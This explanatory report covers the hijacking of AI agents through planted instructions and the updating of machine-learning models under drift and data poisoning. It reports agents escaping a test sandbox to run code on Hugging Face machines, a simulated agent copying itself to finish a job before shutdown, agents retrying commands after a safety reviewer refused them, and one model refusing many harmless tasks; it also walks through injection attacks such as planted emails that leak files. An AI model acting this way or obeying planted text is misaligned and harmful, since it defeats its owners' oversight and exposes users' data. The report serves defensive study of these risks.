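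Attacks worked better when the attacker used a stronger model. Agents running on the smaller Gemini Flash models did not succeed against Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, while agents running on Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. An attack success rate measured when an agent is approved can therefore become outdated as attackers gain access to better models, even if nobody changes the agent.

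A model's resistance to old attacks is also a poor guide to how well it will resist new ones. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Someone who tested only those attacks might wrongly conclude that developers had nearly solved the problem.

Measured success rates also depend on how a test is implemented and scored. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, lists a success rate of 31% for the standard attack on GPT-4o, compared with 48% on the original leaderboard. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, the average attack success rate across models was 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when a set of rules did. A model can also have a low rate because it is bad at the tasks themselves. Reflection points out that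 Nemotron 3 Ultra, hijacked in only 1.2% of runs, completes few tasks even when nobody attacks it.

The most informative figure for an agent's owner would come from testing that agent, with its real tools and defences, against adaptive attacks, allowing as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. Few published figures meet all these conditions.

### Attacks on products in use

The Cline case shows that hijacking can have consequences outside a test. Most other publicly known cases, such as the one involving a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, are demonstrations by researchers.

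TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a demonstration on Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus reported it to the user as malicious, but the researchers found that the agent had already begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

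They then disguised a harmless piece of code with an unusual encoding. In trying to decode the email, Manus ran the code on its server and warned the user only afterwards. A warning at that point helps with recovery, but it would not have prevented the theft of a password. The company has since fixed this flaw.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had compromised AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser, and an agent's memory. An attack through memory can last longer than one through an email, because an agent that saves a planted instruction in its notes may read it again during later tasks.

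It is unclear how often criminals hijack agents. The tools that Underhill reported are evidence that criminals are interested, but not that they have succeeded. Few attacks have been confirmed. They may be rare, or victims may not notice them, since a hijacked agent can leave the harmful action out of its report. The potential gains are growing as people connect agents to more accounts. TechRadar cites a report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

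### Agents that overreach without an attacker

An agent can also act without its owner's authorisation when no outsider is involved. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* summarises investigations of the incident by OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they coordinated by using an internal software registry as a message board and found a way out. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

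This was not hijacking, because nobody had planted an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The agents were trying to complete the tasks OpenAI had set them, but used methods it had not allowed. OpenAI attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued a goal in ways their developers had not intended.

Reflection observed something similar in a simulation. When Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. Before doing so, it usually wrote in its reasoning that this was against the rules. The job contained no planted instruction, so overreach alone explains the behaviour.

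Overreach and hijacking can look the same in a log, as a series of valid tool calls that the user never requested. To tell them apart, an investigator can look in the agent's input for an instruction to take the action, remove it and run the agent again several times. If the action stops, the instruction probably caused it; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the model or the task. Several runs are necessary because a hijacked agent does not follow a planted instruction every time.

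The message board makes the distinction less clear. Some agents may have joined the break-in because of what others had posted, acting on text they had read much as a hijacked agent does. But the posts came from OpenAI's own agents and did not serve an outsider's purpose. If an attacker had been able to post there, the board could have spread a planted instruction to hundreds of agents.

Which safeguards would have helped also depends on the cause. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions might have protected Cline's agent, but it would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, where there was no attacker's text to find. Tighter limits on what an agent can access could have reduced the damage in both cases.

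## Defences against agent hijacking

Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or filtering them out before the model reads them, makes a hijack less likely. Narrow permissions, human confirmation and backups mostly leave that probability unchanged but limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. An owner needs to know whether a defence reduces the probability or the damage, because a low probability does not give enough protection if one success would be ruinous and the attacker can keep trying.

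### Probability and consequence: a worked example

Suppose a consultant's agent can read emails from outsiders, read her private files and send messages. An attacker emails her instructions for the agent to forward a client's file. If the agent obeys, every step uses a permission it has for a good reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls hijacking especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions.

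If each planted email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hijack over 100 emails is 63%. A filter that stops 90% of the attacks that would have worked reduces this to about 10%, but she still loses the client's file if one succeeds. The table shows what happens if she removes one of the agent's abilities instead.

| The agent has | Worst result of a planted email | What the consultant gives up |
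|---|---|---|
| Mail, files and sending | The attacker receives her clients' files | Nothing |
| Mail and files | She reads a false summary or draft | She has to send every message herself |
| Mail and sending | The agent forwards other emails or writes to her contacts in her name | Replies that draw on her files |
| Files and sending | None, because the agent never reads the email | Help with outside mail |

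Removing the agent's ability to send messages leaves the chance of a hijack at 63%, but a hijacked agent can then leak files only if it has another way to get data out. Web browsing is one such way, because an agent can write a file's contents into the address of a page it requests. Removing its access to outside mail lowers the chance of a hijack, although an attacker could still plant text in a shared file.

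An agent does not have to lose an ability permanently. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The agent could therefore read strangers' mail without being able to access files or send messages, then regain both abilities in a new session that does not contain the mail.

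### Training the model

To train a model to give text from tools less authority than the user's request, developers need examples of attacks, which they increasingly generate automatically. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker, rewarding it for successful hijacks. Before settling on an attack, this model can test drafts in a simulator and use the resulting record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise them. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

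In one hijacking attack, a planted email told an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large gains from this kind of training. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. On 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, the estimated chance of a hijack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

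The Gray Swan figures are a better guide than OpenAI's own test, because that test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI also uses in training. Even so, they do not show how much of the result is due to the training, because Astra is also a new model and Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled.

Results on a developer's own attacks may not carry over to other people's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was the more vulnerable of the two on a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used, where the chance of a hijack within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna and 20.0% for Sol.

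Training a model to resist hijacking adds no steps for the user, but it could make the model too suspicious. OpenAI says its method preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but gives no figure for this alongside the attack results. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks based on AgentDojo. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks. If so, it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

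### Filters on inputs and outputs

An input filter is usually a separate classifier that checks each email, web page or other tool result before the agent acts on it. It can remove suspicious text, warn the agent or stop the task. An output filter checks the tool calls the agent proposes and blocks any that look dangerous.

Some filters protect agents much better than others. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

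The Opus 5 system card gives newer results. In the table, the percentages are shares of attempts, and the brackets show the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. The coding and computer-use tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario and used only input filters. The browser test allowed 10 attempts and used both input and output filters, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode. All results are for models with extended thinking on.

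| Test | Model | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

In the browser test, the filters protected Opus 4.8 almost completely, although attackers could hijack the unprotected model in most scenarios. In the computer-use test, input filters alone protected the same model much less, and the attacker succeeded in at least as many scenarios as without them. The browser test also used a second filter and involved far fewer attempts, and either may explain the difference.

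Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The coding results for Opus 5 may also understate its vulnerability, because the attacker had practised on earlier models.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the input and output filters independently. If each filter missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But an attack that looks like routine business could get past both filters for the same reason, so the combined miss rate might be higher.

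Filters also interrupt legitimate work. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results and its errors are independent, about 26% of tasks with 30 harmless results will have at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports the benefit of its filters but gives no figures for tasks lost to them.

Blocking a list of forbidden phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", is an especially weak defence because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

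Defences that stop fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that most either made the agent considerably less useful or left it insecure. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

Anthropic argues that adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. Its test attackers can refine their text against the exact scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually do not know how the target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. This argument works well for a company's internal agent, but it is weaker for a popular product, since an attacker can open an account and practise on a copy.

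Blocking an action can also prompt the agent to look for a way round the block. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands from a coding agent. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. The test included no planted instructions, but an attacker could plant one telling the agent to keep trying.

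### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes deceive a model, and to prevent the deceived model from choosing actions. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues, who also built AgentDojo, proposed such a design, called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that CaMeL extends Willison's idea of using two language models. One plans the actions and never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

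Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of Monday's meeting and email a summary to her colleague Priya. An attacker has added an instruction to the notes to send the payroll file to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. **Planning.** The planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Priya.
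2. **Fetching.** Conventional software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. **Reading.** The interpreter gives the notes to the second model and stores the summary that comes back. The planted instruction may distort the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, so nobody sends the payroll file.
4. **Tagging.** The interpreter labels every stored value with its origin and with limits on its use. The summary inherits the restrictions on the notes.
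5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with security policies. One policy might allow the summary to go only to people who already have access to the notes.

The labels and policies matter when the program takes a detail from untrusted text. If the user asked the agent to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the second model would have to find that person's address in the notes, where an attacker could have planted a false one. The program would run as planned and send the summary to the attacker unless a policy prevented it. A policy about recipients would not stop the agent from sending a false summary to the right person.

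Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Across five models, with 949 attack cases each, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks were too weak. They did not enable any security policies, so the test measured only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

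The few attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. In the researchers' demonstration, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent, then asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ends up inside that request. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider. The attack works even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

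CaMeL can make an agent much less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks without attacks, it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Passing instructions and data separately reduced it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the tasks.

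Much of the difficulty of using CaMeL comes from planning before seeing any data. The planning model needs information about the form of each tool's results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it to every tool description. Some requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", cannot be planned in advance. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the text in this way, so CaMeL is hardest to use for some of the requests that most need protection.

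### Narrow permissions

Conventional software can also limit which tools an agent may use, and for what. Progent, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. Adaptive attacks weakened four of the five defences that had blocked nearly all fixed attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent, but they did not weaken Progent. Progent does not have to recognise planted text, but like CaMeL it needs a clear request to work out which actions to permit.

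An attacker may still be able to misuse a permitted tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. If the sandbox allows outgoing email, a hijacked agent can put sensitive data into a message that looks ordinary. Restricting who the agent can email would help, but the owner would have to update the restrictions whenever the agent needed to write to someone new.

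Restrictions on websites more obviously limit what users can do with an agent. In August 2025, Anthropic blocked its browser agent from financial services and some other categories of site, so users could no longer give it tasks there. Together with other measures, including better instructions to the model, the block reduced the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent worked without supervision. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

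Users can narrow an agent's permissions themselves. OpenAI advises people to keep Atlas logged out of their accounts unless a task requires them, and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to take any action their email seems to need.

### Human confirmation

Many agents ask for approval before consequential actions such as buying something or publishing a post. OpenAI tested a version of this safeguard in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of tests without a confirmation policy, compared with 8.0% when its instructions specified when to ask. In the tests for unauthorised transactions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve.

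These tests measured an agent's own mistakes, not its response to planted instructions. The difference matters because OpenAI's policy is itself an instruction, and a hijacked model might ignore it and act without asking the user. Confirmation is more reliable if conventional software intercepts every payment or outgoing message and waits for the user's approval, regardless of the model's output.

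Asking users to approve an agent's actions prevents hijacking only if they notice that something is wrong. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and every request is legitimate for months, people will probably start approving requests without reading them. People would pay more attention to fewer requests. Each request should also show the actual recipient, amount or attachment instead of the agent's description, which planted text might have influenced.

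### Logging and undo

Logs can help people detect a hijack, but they do not prevent one. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so a series of failed calls may be an early warning. People cannot read such long logs in full, so in practice they need software to flag unusual actions, which brings back the problem of false alarms. Complete logs also contain copies of the user's private data, which the owner must protect too.

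Only some of an agent's actions can be reversed. An owner can restore deleted files from a backup that the agent cannot reach, or return a document to an earlier version, but cannot undo the disclosure of a file to a stranger. For the consultant's agent, a ten-minute delay on outgoing messages would make some irreversible actions reversible, but only if she or a monitoring program checked the queue. It would also slow down every legitimate message.

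### Can language models solve the problem themselves?

Security specialists, developers and academic researchers broadly agree that nobody has solved agent hijacking. They disagree about how much of the solution can come from better models and how much must come from the software around them.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks. He considers the common comparison with database attacks dangerous because the remedy for those has no equivalent in a model that only predicts the next piece of text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider may always be able to persuade it to misuse its authority. He advises making attacks less likely and limiting their impact, chiefly with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk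 may be a poor use for a language model.

OpenAI took a similar view two weeks later, writing that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared hijacking to online scams, which people still fall for, and expected continuous training and other safeguards to make attacks rarer and more expensive. In November 2025, Anthropic considered even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk, but hoped that agents would eventually handle high-value tasks without significant danger.

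The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but notes that this result required Anthropic's extra filters. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

Academic researchers tend to put more trust in the design of the whole system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that cautious prompts and additional training provide no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan. It does not guarantee that a summary is true, and the messaging-agent example shows that it can fail when agents are combined.

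The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. Willison wants complete reliability before agents act unsupervised, while developers judge progress by how rare and expensive successful attacks become. David C's argument about prediction shows why a model offers no guarantee, but it does not establish a minimum error rate. In Anthropic's browser test, the hijacking rate for the unprotected model fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5, so training can clearly reduce hijacking a lot. But the strongest attacker that Kurakin and colleagues tested still hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios.

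A low failure rate may be good enough for an agent that can only draft replies, but an agent that pays invoices needs a limit on what one successful attack can cost, such as a list of approved payees and a spending cap that the model cannot change.

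## Updating a model when data may be changing or poisoned

An owner who finds that drift has made a model worse will usually want to update it with recent data. But if an attacker supplied some of those data, the update may do more harm than the drift. So the owner has to decide how quickly the model should learn from new data and what to check before it does.

### Ways to respond to drift

| Response | What it needs | How fast it acts | What it can break |
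|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration (correcting the model's probabilities) | A recent estimate of how common the outcome is, or a modest number of labels | Hours, once the estimate exists | Little, but it leaves a wrong ranking of cases as it was |
| Scheduled retraining | A steady supply of labelled cases and staff to test each version | Up to one full interval, plus testing | The new version may forget rare cases or learn from poisoned ones |
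| Retraining after an alarm | The same, plus a drift detector | The detector's delay, plus training and testing | A false alarm can replace a good model with a worse one |
| Continuous learning | Labels that arrive automatically, and automatic checks | Minutes to days | No version lasts long enough for thorough testing |
| A simpler rule, or people | A rule or trained staff, ready in advance | Minutes to hours | Decisions become cruder or slower |
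| Withdrawal | Someone with the authority to switch the system off | At once | Users lose the correct outputs too |

Recalibration is enough when only the frequency of an outcome has changed. When fraud doubled in the earlier example, the bank could have corrected the model by roughly doubling the odds of fraud it gave each payment. This would not help against the new fraud method, because the model gives fraudulent payments made that way the same low scores as honest ones, so recalibrating would change both scores equally.

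Retraining can teach the model the new method if the recent data include correctly labelled examples of it. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated retraining a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 85.2% in 2019 to 79.9% in 2024, and its error in forecasting daily bed use almost quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC was 83.8% in 2024 and the bed-use error was smaller than in 2019. Monthly retraining worked about as well.

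*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* also found little difference between retraining schedules. Over six years, the average AUC was 89.2% with quarterly retraining, 89.3% with half-yearly retraining and 87.5% for a frozen model. The frozen model's AUC was higher than in training, but its average daily bed error had risen from 0.04 to 7.42, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have seen no reason to retrain. When nobody is attacking the model, as in this study, a slower schedule seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and it gives staff more time to test each version.

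Continuous learning removes most of the delay between drift and a model update. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients that update themselves, and argues that they can quickly correct even drift that appears as soon as they enter use. The evidence comes from past records. The paper also warns that the data feeds and retraining programs need their own maintenance and monitoring.

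If no update is ready, the owner needs a fallback. Moskalenko and colleagues recommend preparing an ordered series of reduced modes, and a "neutral" state that prevents further damage until someone has diagnosed the problem. People can take over only if they have enough time. The bank's staff check about 6,700 flagged payments in every 100,000, so checking every payment would take about 15 times as much work. A fixed rule, such as holding large payments to new recipients, is more realistic. It would miss more fraud, but an attacker could not poison it because it does not learn. Withdrawing a system works if its users can manage without it, as hospital staff in Michigan did when the university paused its sepsis alerts.

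### Fast learning also helps an attacker

A model that adapts quickly to new data also adapts quickly to false data. Suppose a bank flags all payments of a certain type whenever it estimates that more than 5% of them are fraudulent. Each week it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × this week's fraud rate

The weight of new data, w, lies between 0 and 1. The estimate starts at 10%. Then the fraudsters move on and the true rate falls to zero, so the bank should stop flagging these payments. After n weeks, its estimate is

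10% × (1 − w)ⁿ

Now suppose fraud continues at 10%, but an attacker changes the labels so that the weekly data show no fraud. The bank receives exactly the same numbers, so its estimate falls in the same way.

| Weight w | Estimate after one week with no reported fraud | Weeks until the bank stops flagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 10% | Never |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 1 |

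The last column gives both the time the bank needs to adapt to a real change and the time an attacker must keep up the deception, so any choice of w that shortens one also shortens the other. When w is 0.6, one week of false data is enough for the attack to succeed. When w is 0.05, staff have 14 weeks to notice the attack, but if the fall in fraud is real, honest customers face needless checks for just as long.

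A false week moves the estimate by 10w percentage points, and the error is then multiplied by 1 − w each week, so the weekly errors add up to 10 points for any w above zero. A small w spreads this total over more weeks, which helps because an error of half a point changes no decisions. But if the attacker persists until the estimate is close to zero, a bank with w = 0.05 will need another 14 weeks of true data before it starts flagging again.

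Attackers rarely control all the data. If an attacker can only add honest payments, and these make up a share a of the week's total, the reported fraud rate is 10% × (1 − a). The estimate can't fall below that however long the attack lasts, so the attacker would have to supply more than half the payments to stop the flags. Because a determines how far an attacker can move the model, while the weight w determines how fast, limiting how much any one source can contribute protects the model without making it slower to learn from everyone else.

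The same trade-off applies to models that are retrained from scratch. If a bank retrains its model every month on the last 12 months of data, the newest month has about one-twelfth of the weight. If it uses only the last two months, the newest month has about half. A model that learns from one batch at a time is even more exposed. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. An attacker who controls one batch can break that assumption, even if the batch is a tiny part of all the data the model ever sees.

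### Models that change their own training data

A model can also distort its future training data without an attacker. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

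The paper's simplest example is a biased coin, but the same calculation applies to borrowers. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default if the bank made no predictions. For each percentage point by which the predicted risk exceeds 50%, the default rate rises by 0.2 points.

1. The first model learns from old data and predicts 70%.
2. The bank raises its interest rates, and 74% default.
3. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default.
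4. After more rounds, both figures settle at 75%.

If θ is the predicted risk above 50%, μ the original excess (0.2) and ε the strength of the effect (also 0.2), each round of retraining gives

θ_next = μ + ε × θ

The prediction settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Monitoring would show that its predictions match the outcomes perfectly, even though the bank's own decisions caused five percentage points of the default rate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine, where a model can remain accurate after deployment and still harm patients.

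A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest possible error. In this example, squared error is lowest at a predicted risk of μ/(1 − 2ε), or 83%, and about 77% of the group would then default. Exaggerating the risk makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict, so a bank that cared only about prediction error would do its customers more harm.

Repeated retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is suitably convex and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this result to some cases where the model strongly affects the data, provided that the data keep a small stable signal and the owner constrains the training suitably.

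In medicine, acting on a model's prediction often prevents the outcome it predicted. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert, a doctor gives antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis. A model retrained on that record may learn that the warning signs were harmless. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) describes this as "updating away useful signals". *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) reports the same difficulty with a score used in Scotland. General practitioners could already see the third version, and might have acted on it, while the developers were preparing the fourth. Recording who received an intervention helps, but doctors treat the sickest patients first, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would still mislead. The EU AI Act has a rule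 on feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

### When opponents cause the drift

In spam, malware and fraud detection, people change their behaviour because a model is blocking them. *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a comment that practitioners sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in about 2022, traces this behaviour to an attack on a Sophos spam filter in 2003. It says malware models need retraining monthly and spam models perhaps weekly. A malware model's false alarms stay rare because harmless software changes slowly, but the number of missed threats jumps a few months after release, once a way to evade the model has spread.

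The comment recommends tracking how long attackers take to get past a model and how quickly its owner responds. A model that takes longer to get past is more likely to last until the next scheduled retraining. Owners can also rely on inputs that attackers find hard to change. According to the comment, Facebook's spam model in 2018 used the behaviour of accounts, not the content of messages.

Drift caused by an opponent is still a real change that a model should learn. When fraudsters adopt a new method, a bank should train its model on the new frauds, because their labels will eventually be correct. The danger comes from misleading data, which can arise without any tampering when labels arrive late. If the model retrains before customers have complained, the new frauds are still labelled as legitimate, and the model learns to let them through.

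Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that banks also take time to validate new software, so confirming a possible problem after detecting it can take more than six months. Fraudsters can exploit this delay by keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones. In his tests on about 590,000 transactions with artificial drift, monitoring without labels detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that altered only which payments were fraudulent.

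Drift also makes security measures obsolete. A filter that treats unusual data as suspicious will start rejecting good data as normal behaviour changes, and if the owner loosens it to compensate, more poisoned data gets through. The owner also has to repeat security tests after retraining, because the new model may have weaknesses the approved version lacked.

### Telling drift from attack

In the example with the weight w, the real fall in fraud and the attack produced identical numbers, so the bank could not have told them apart. Hu and Duan (2026) prove a more general result in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, for a broad class of methods that limit how far each update can move a model. If an attacker poisons a constant share of the batches and consistently pushes the data in one direction, none of these methods can guarantee that the model converges on the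 right answer. Any limit strict enough to exclude the poison may also exclude legitimate change.

Rarer attacks are easier to detect. Hu and Duan compare two consecutive updates after removing the influence of earlier ones. If the difference is much larger than its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the version before them. In one test, they divided a set of images into 100 batches and poisoned 10. The method identified all the attacks and kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked model. Without the defence, accuracy still looked stable enough to hide the attack. In theory, the bound on the remaining error grows with K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T the total, so doubling the number of poisoned batches quadruples the bound.

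However, this guarantee assumes that the true relation between inputs and outputs never changes. A sudden real drift could also produce a large difference between updates, and the system would then discard the data it needed. Someone therefore still has to check whether an abrupt change is genuine.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that responds to real drift but ignores false drift. They distinguish individual corrupted cases from groups of false cases that form a coherent pattern. Individual corrupted cases mainly interfere with learning from real drift. A coherent group can also trigger a false alarm that makes the system replace a working model with one trained on the attacker's data.

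Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams. With 5% or 10% of labels corrupted, performance fell but remained acceptable. At higher rates the detectors began to fail, and in many cases the classifier's accuracy fell close to random guessing. Coherent groups of false cases did more damage, and the researchers report accuracy worse than guessing under the largest such attack, which added 100 groups of 250 cases, at most 2.5% of any stream. The damage may have outlasted the false data because the detectors kept triggering replacements of the classifier.

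The paper's own detector learns a compressed description of normal data and gives less weight to cases that fit it poorly. Its performance did not drop sharply even when 25% of cases were corrupted. But the corrupted labels were random and the false groups came from standard data generators, so neither attack targeted this detector. An attacker who knew how it worked could try to make false data that fit its description of normal data.

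Researchers have since studied attacks on drift detectors. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that many common detectors fail to detect certain changes, but adds that these changes might be numerically unstable, which could make them hard to exploit. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined malware that must evade both a classifier and a drift detector. In most of their tests, analysts inspected the 500 files that the detector ranked as most unusual. Larger alterations to the malware fooled the classifier more often, but beyond a certain point they made one of the two detectors rank the files as more unusual. A drift detector can therefore make an attack harder even though it was not designed as a defence.

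Evidence from outside the data can help distinguish real change from an attack when statistics cannot. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier, a connection most detectors ignore. For example, a change in shopping habits should affect a bank's current model and an alternative it has not deployed in similar ways. If errors rise mainly in the current model, soon after its release, an attack is a more likely cause. Staff can also check whether the unusual cases come from a few new accounts and whether an independent source confirms the change. None of these clues is conclusive, because an attacker can use many accounts or wait for a real change to disguise the attack.

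### Safer updates

Because an owner often cannot identify the cause in time, an update procedure should limit the damage if the new data turn out to be false. Quarantine holds new data back from training until labels have arrived and staff have checked the source. None of the experiments above tested quarantine, so the argument for it rests on reasoning. Quarantine also delays recovery. If the bank handles 10,000 payments a week, each extra week under the new fraud method means about 60 more missed frauds. A six-week quarantine adds no delay if the bank has to wait six weeks for the labels anyway.

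Checking labels does not stop every attack. In poisoning experiments by Yang and colleagues, every label was correct, but the attacker uploaded harmless programs containing a hidden pattern so that the retrained classifier would associate the pattern with safe software. The poisoning added little to the attacker's success against the classifier, because the strongest patterns already fooled an unpoisoned one about 95% of the time or more. More poison sometimes made the attack on the classifier and detector together less successful. But the experiments show how retraining on the most unusual recent files can let an attacker's uploads into the training set.

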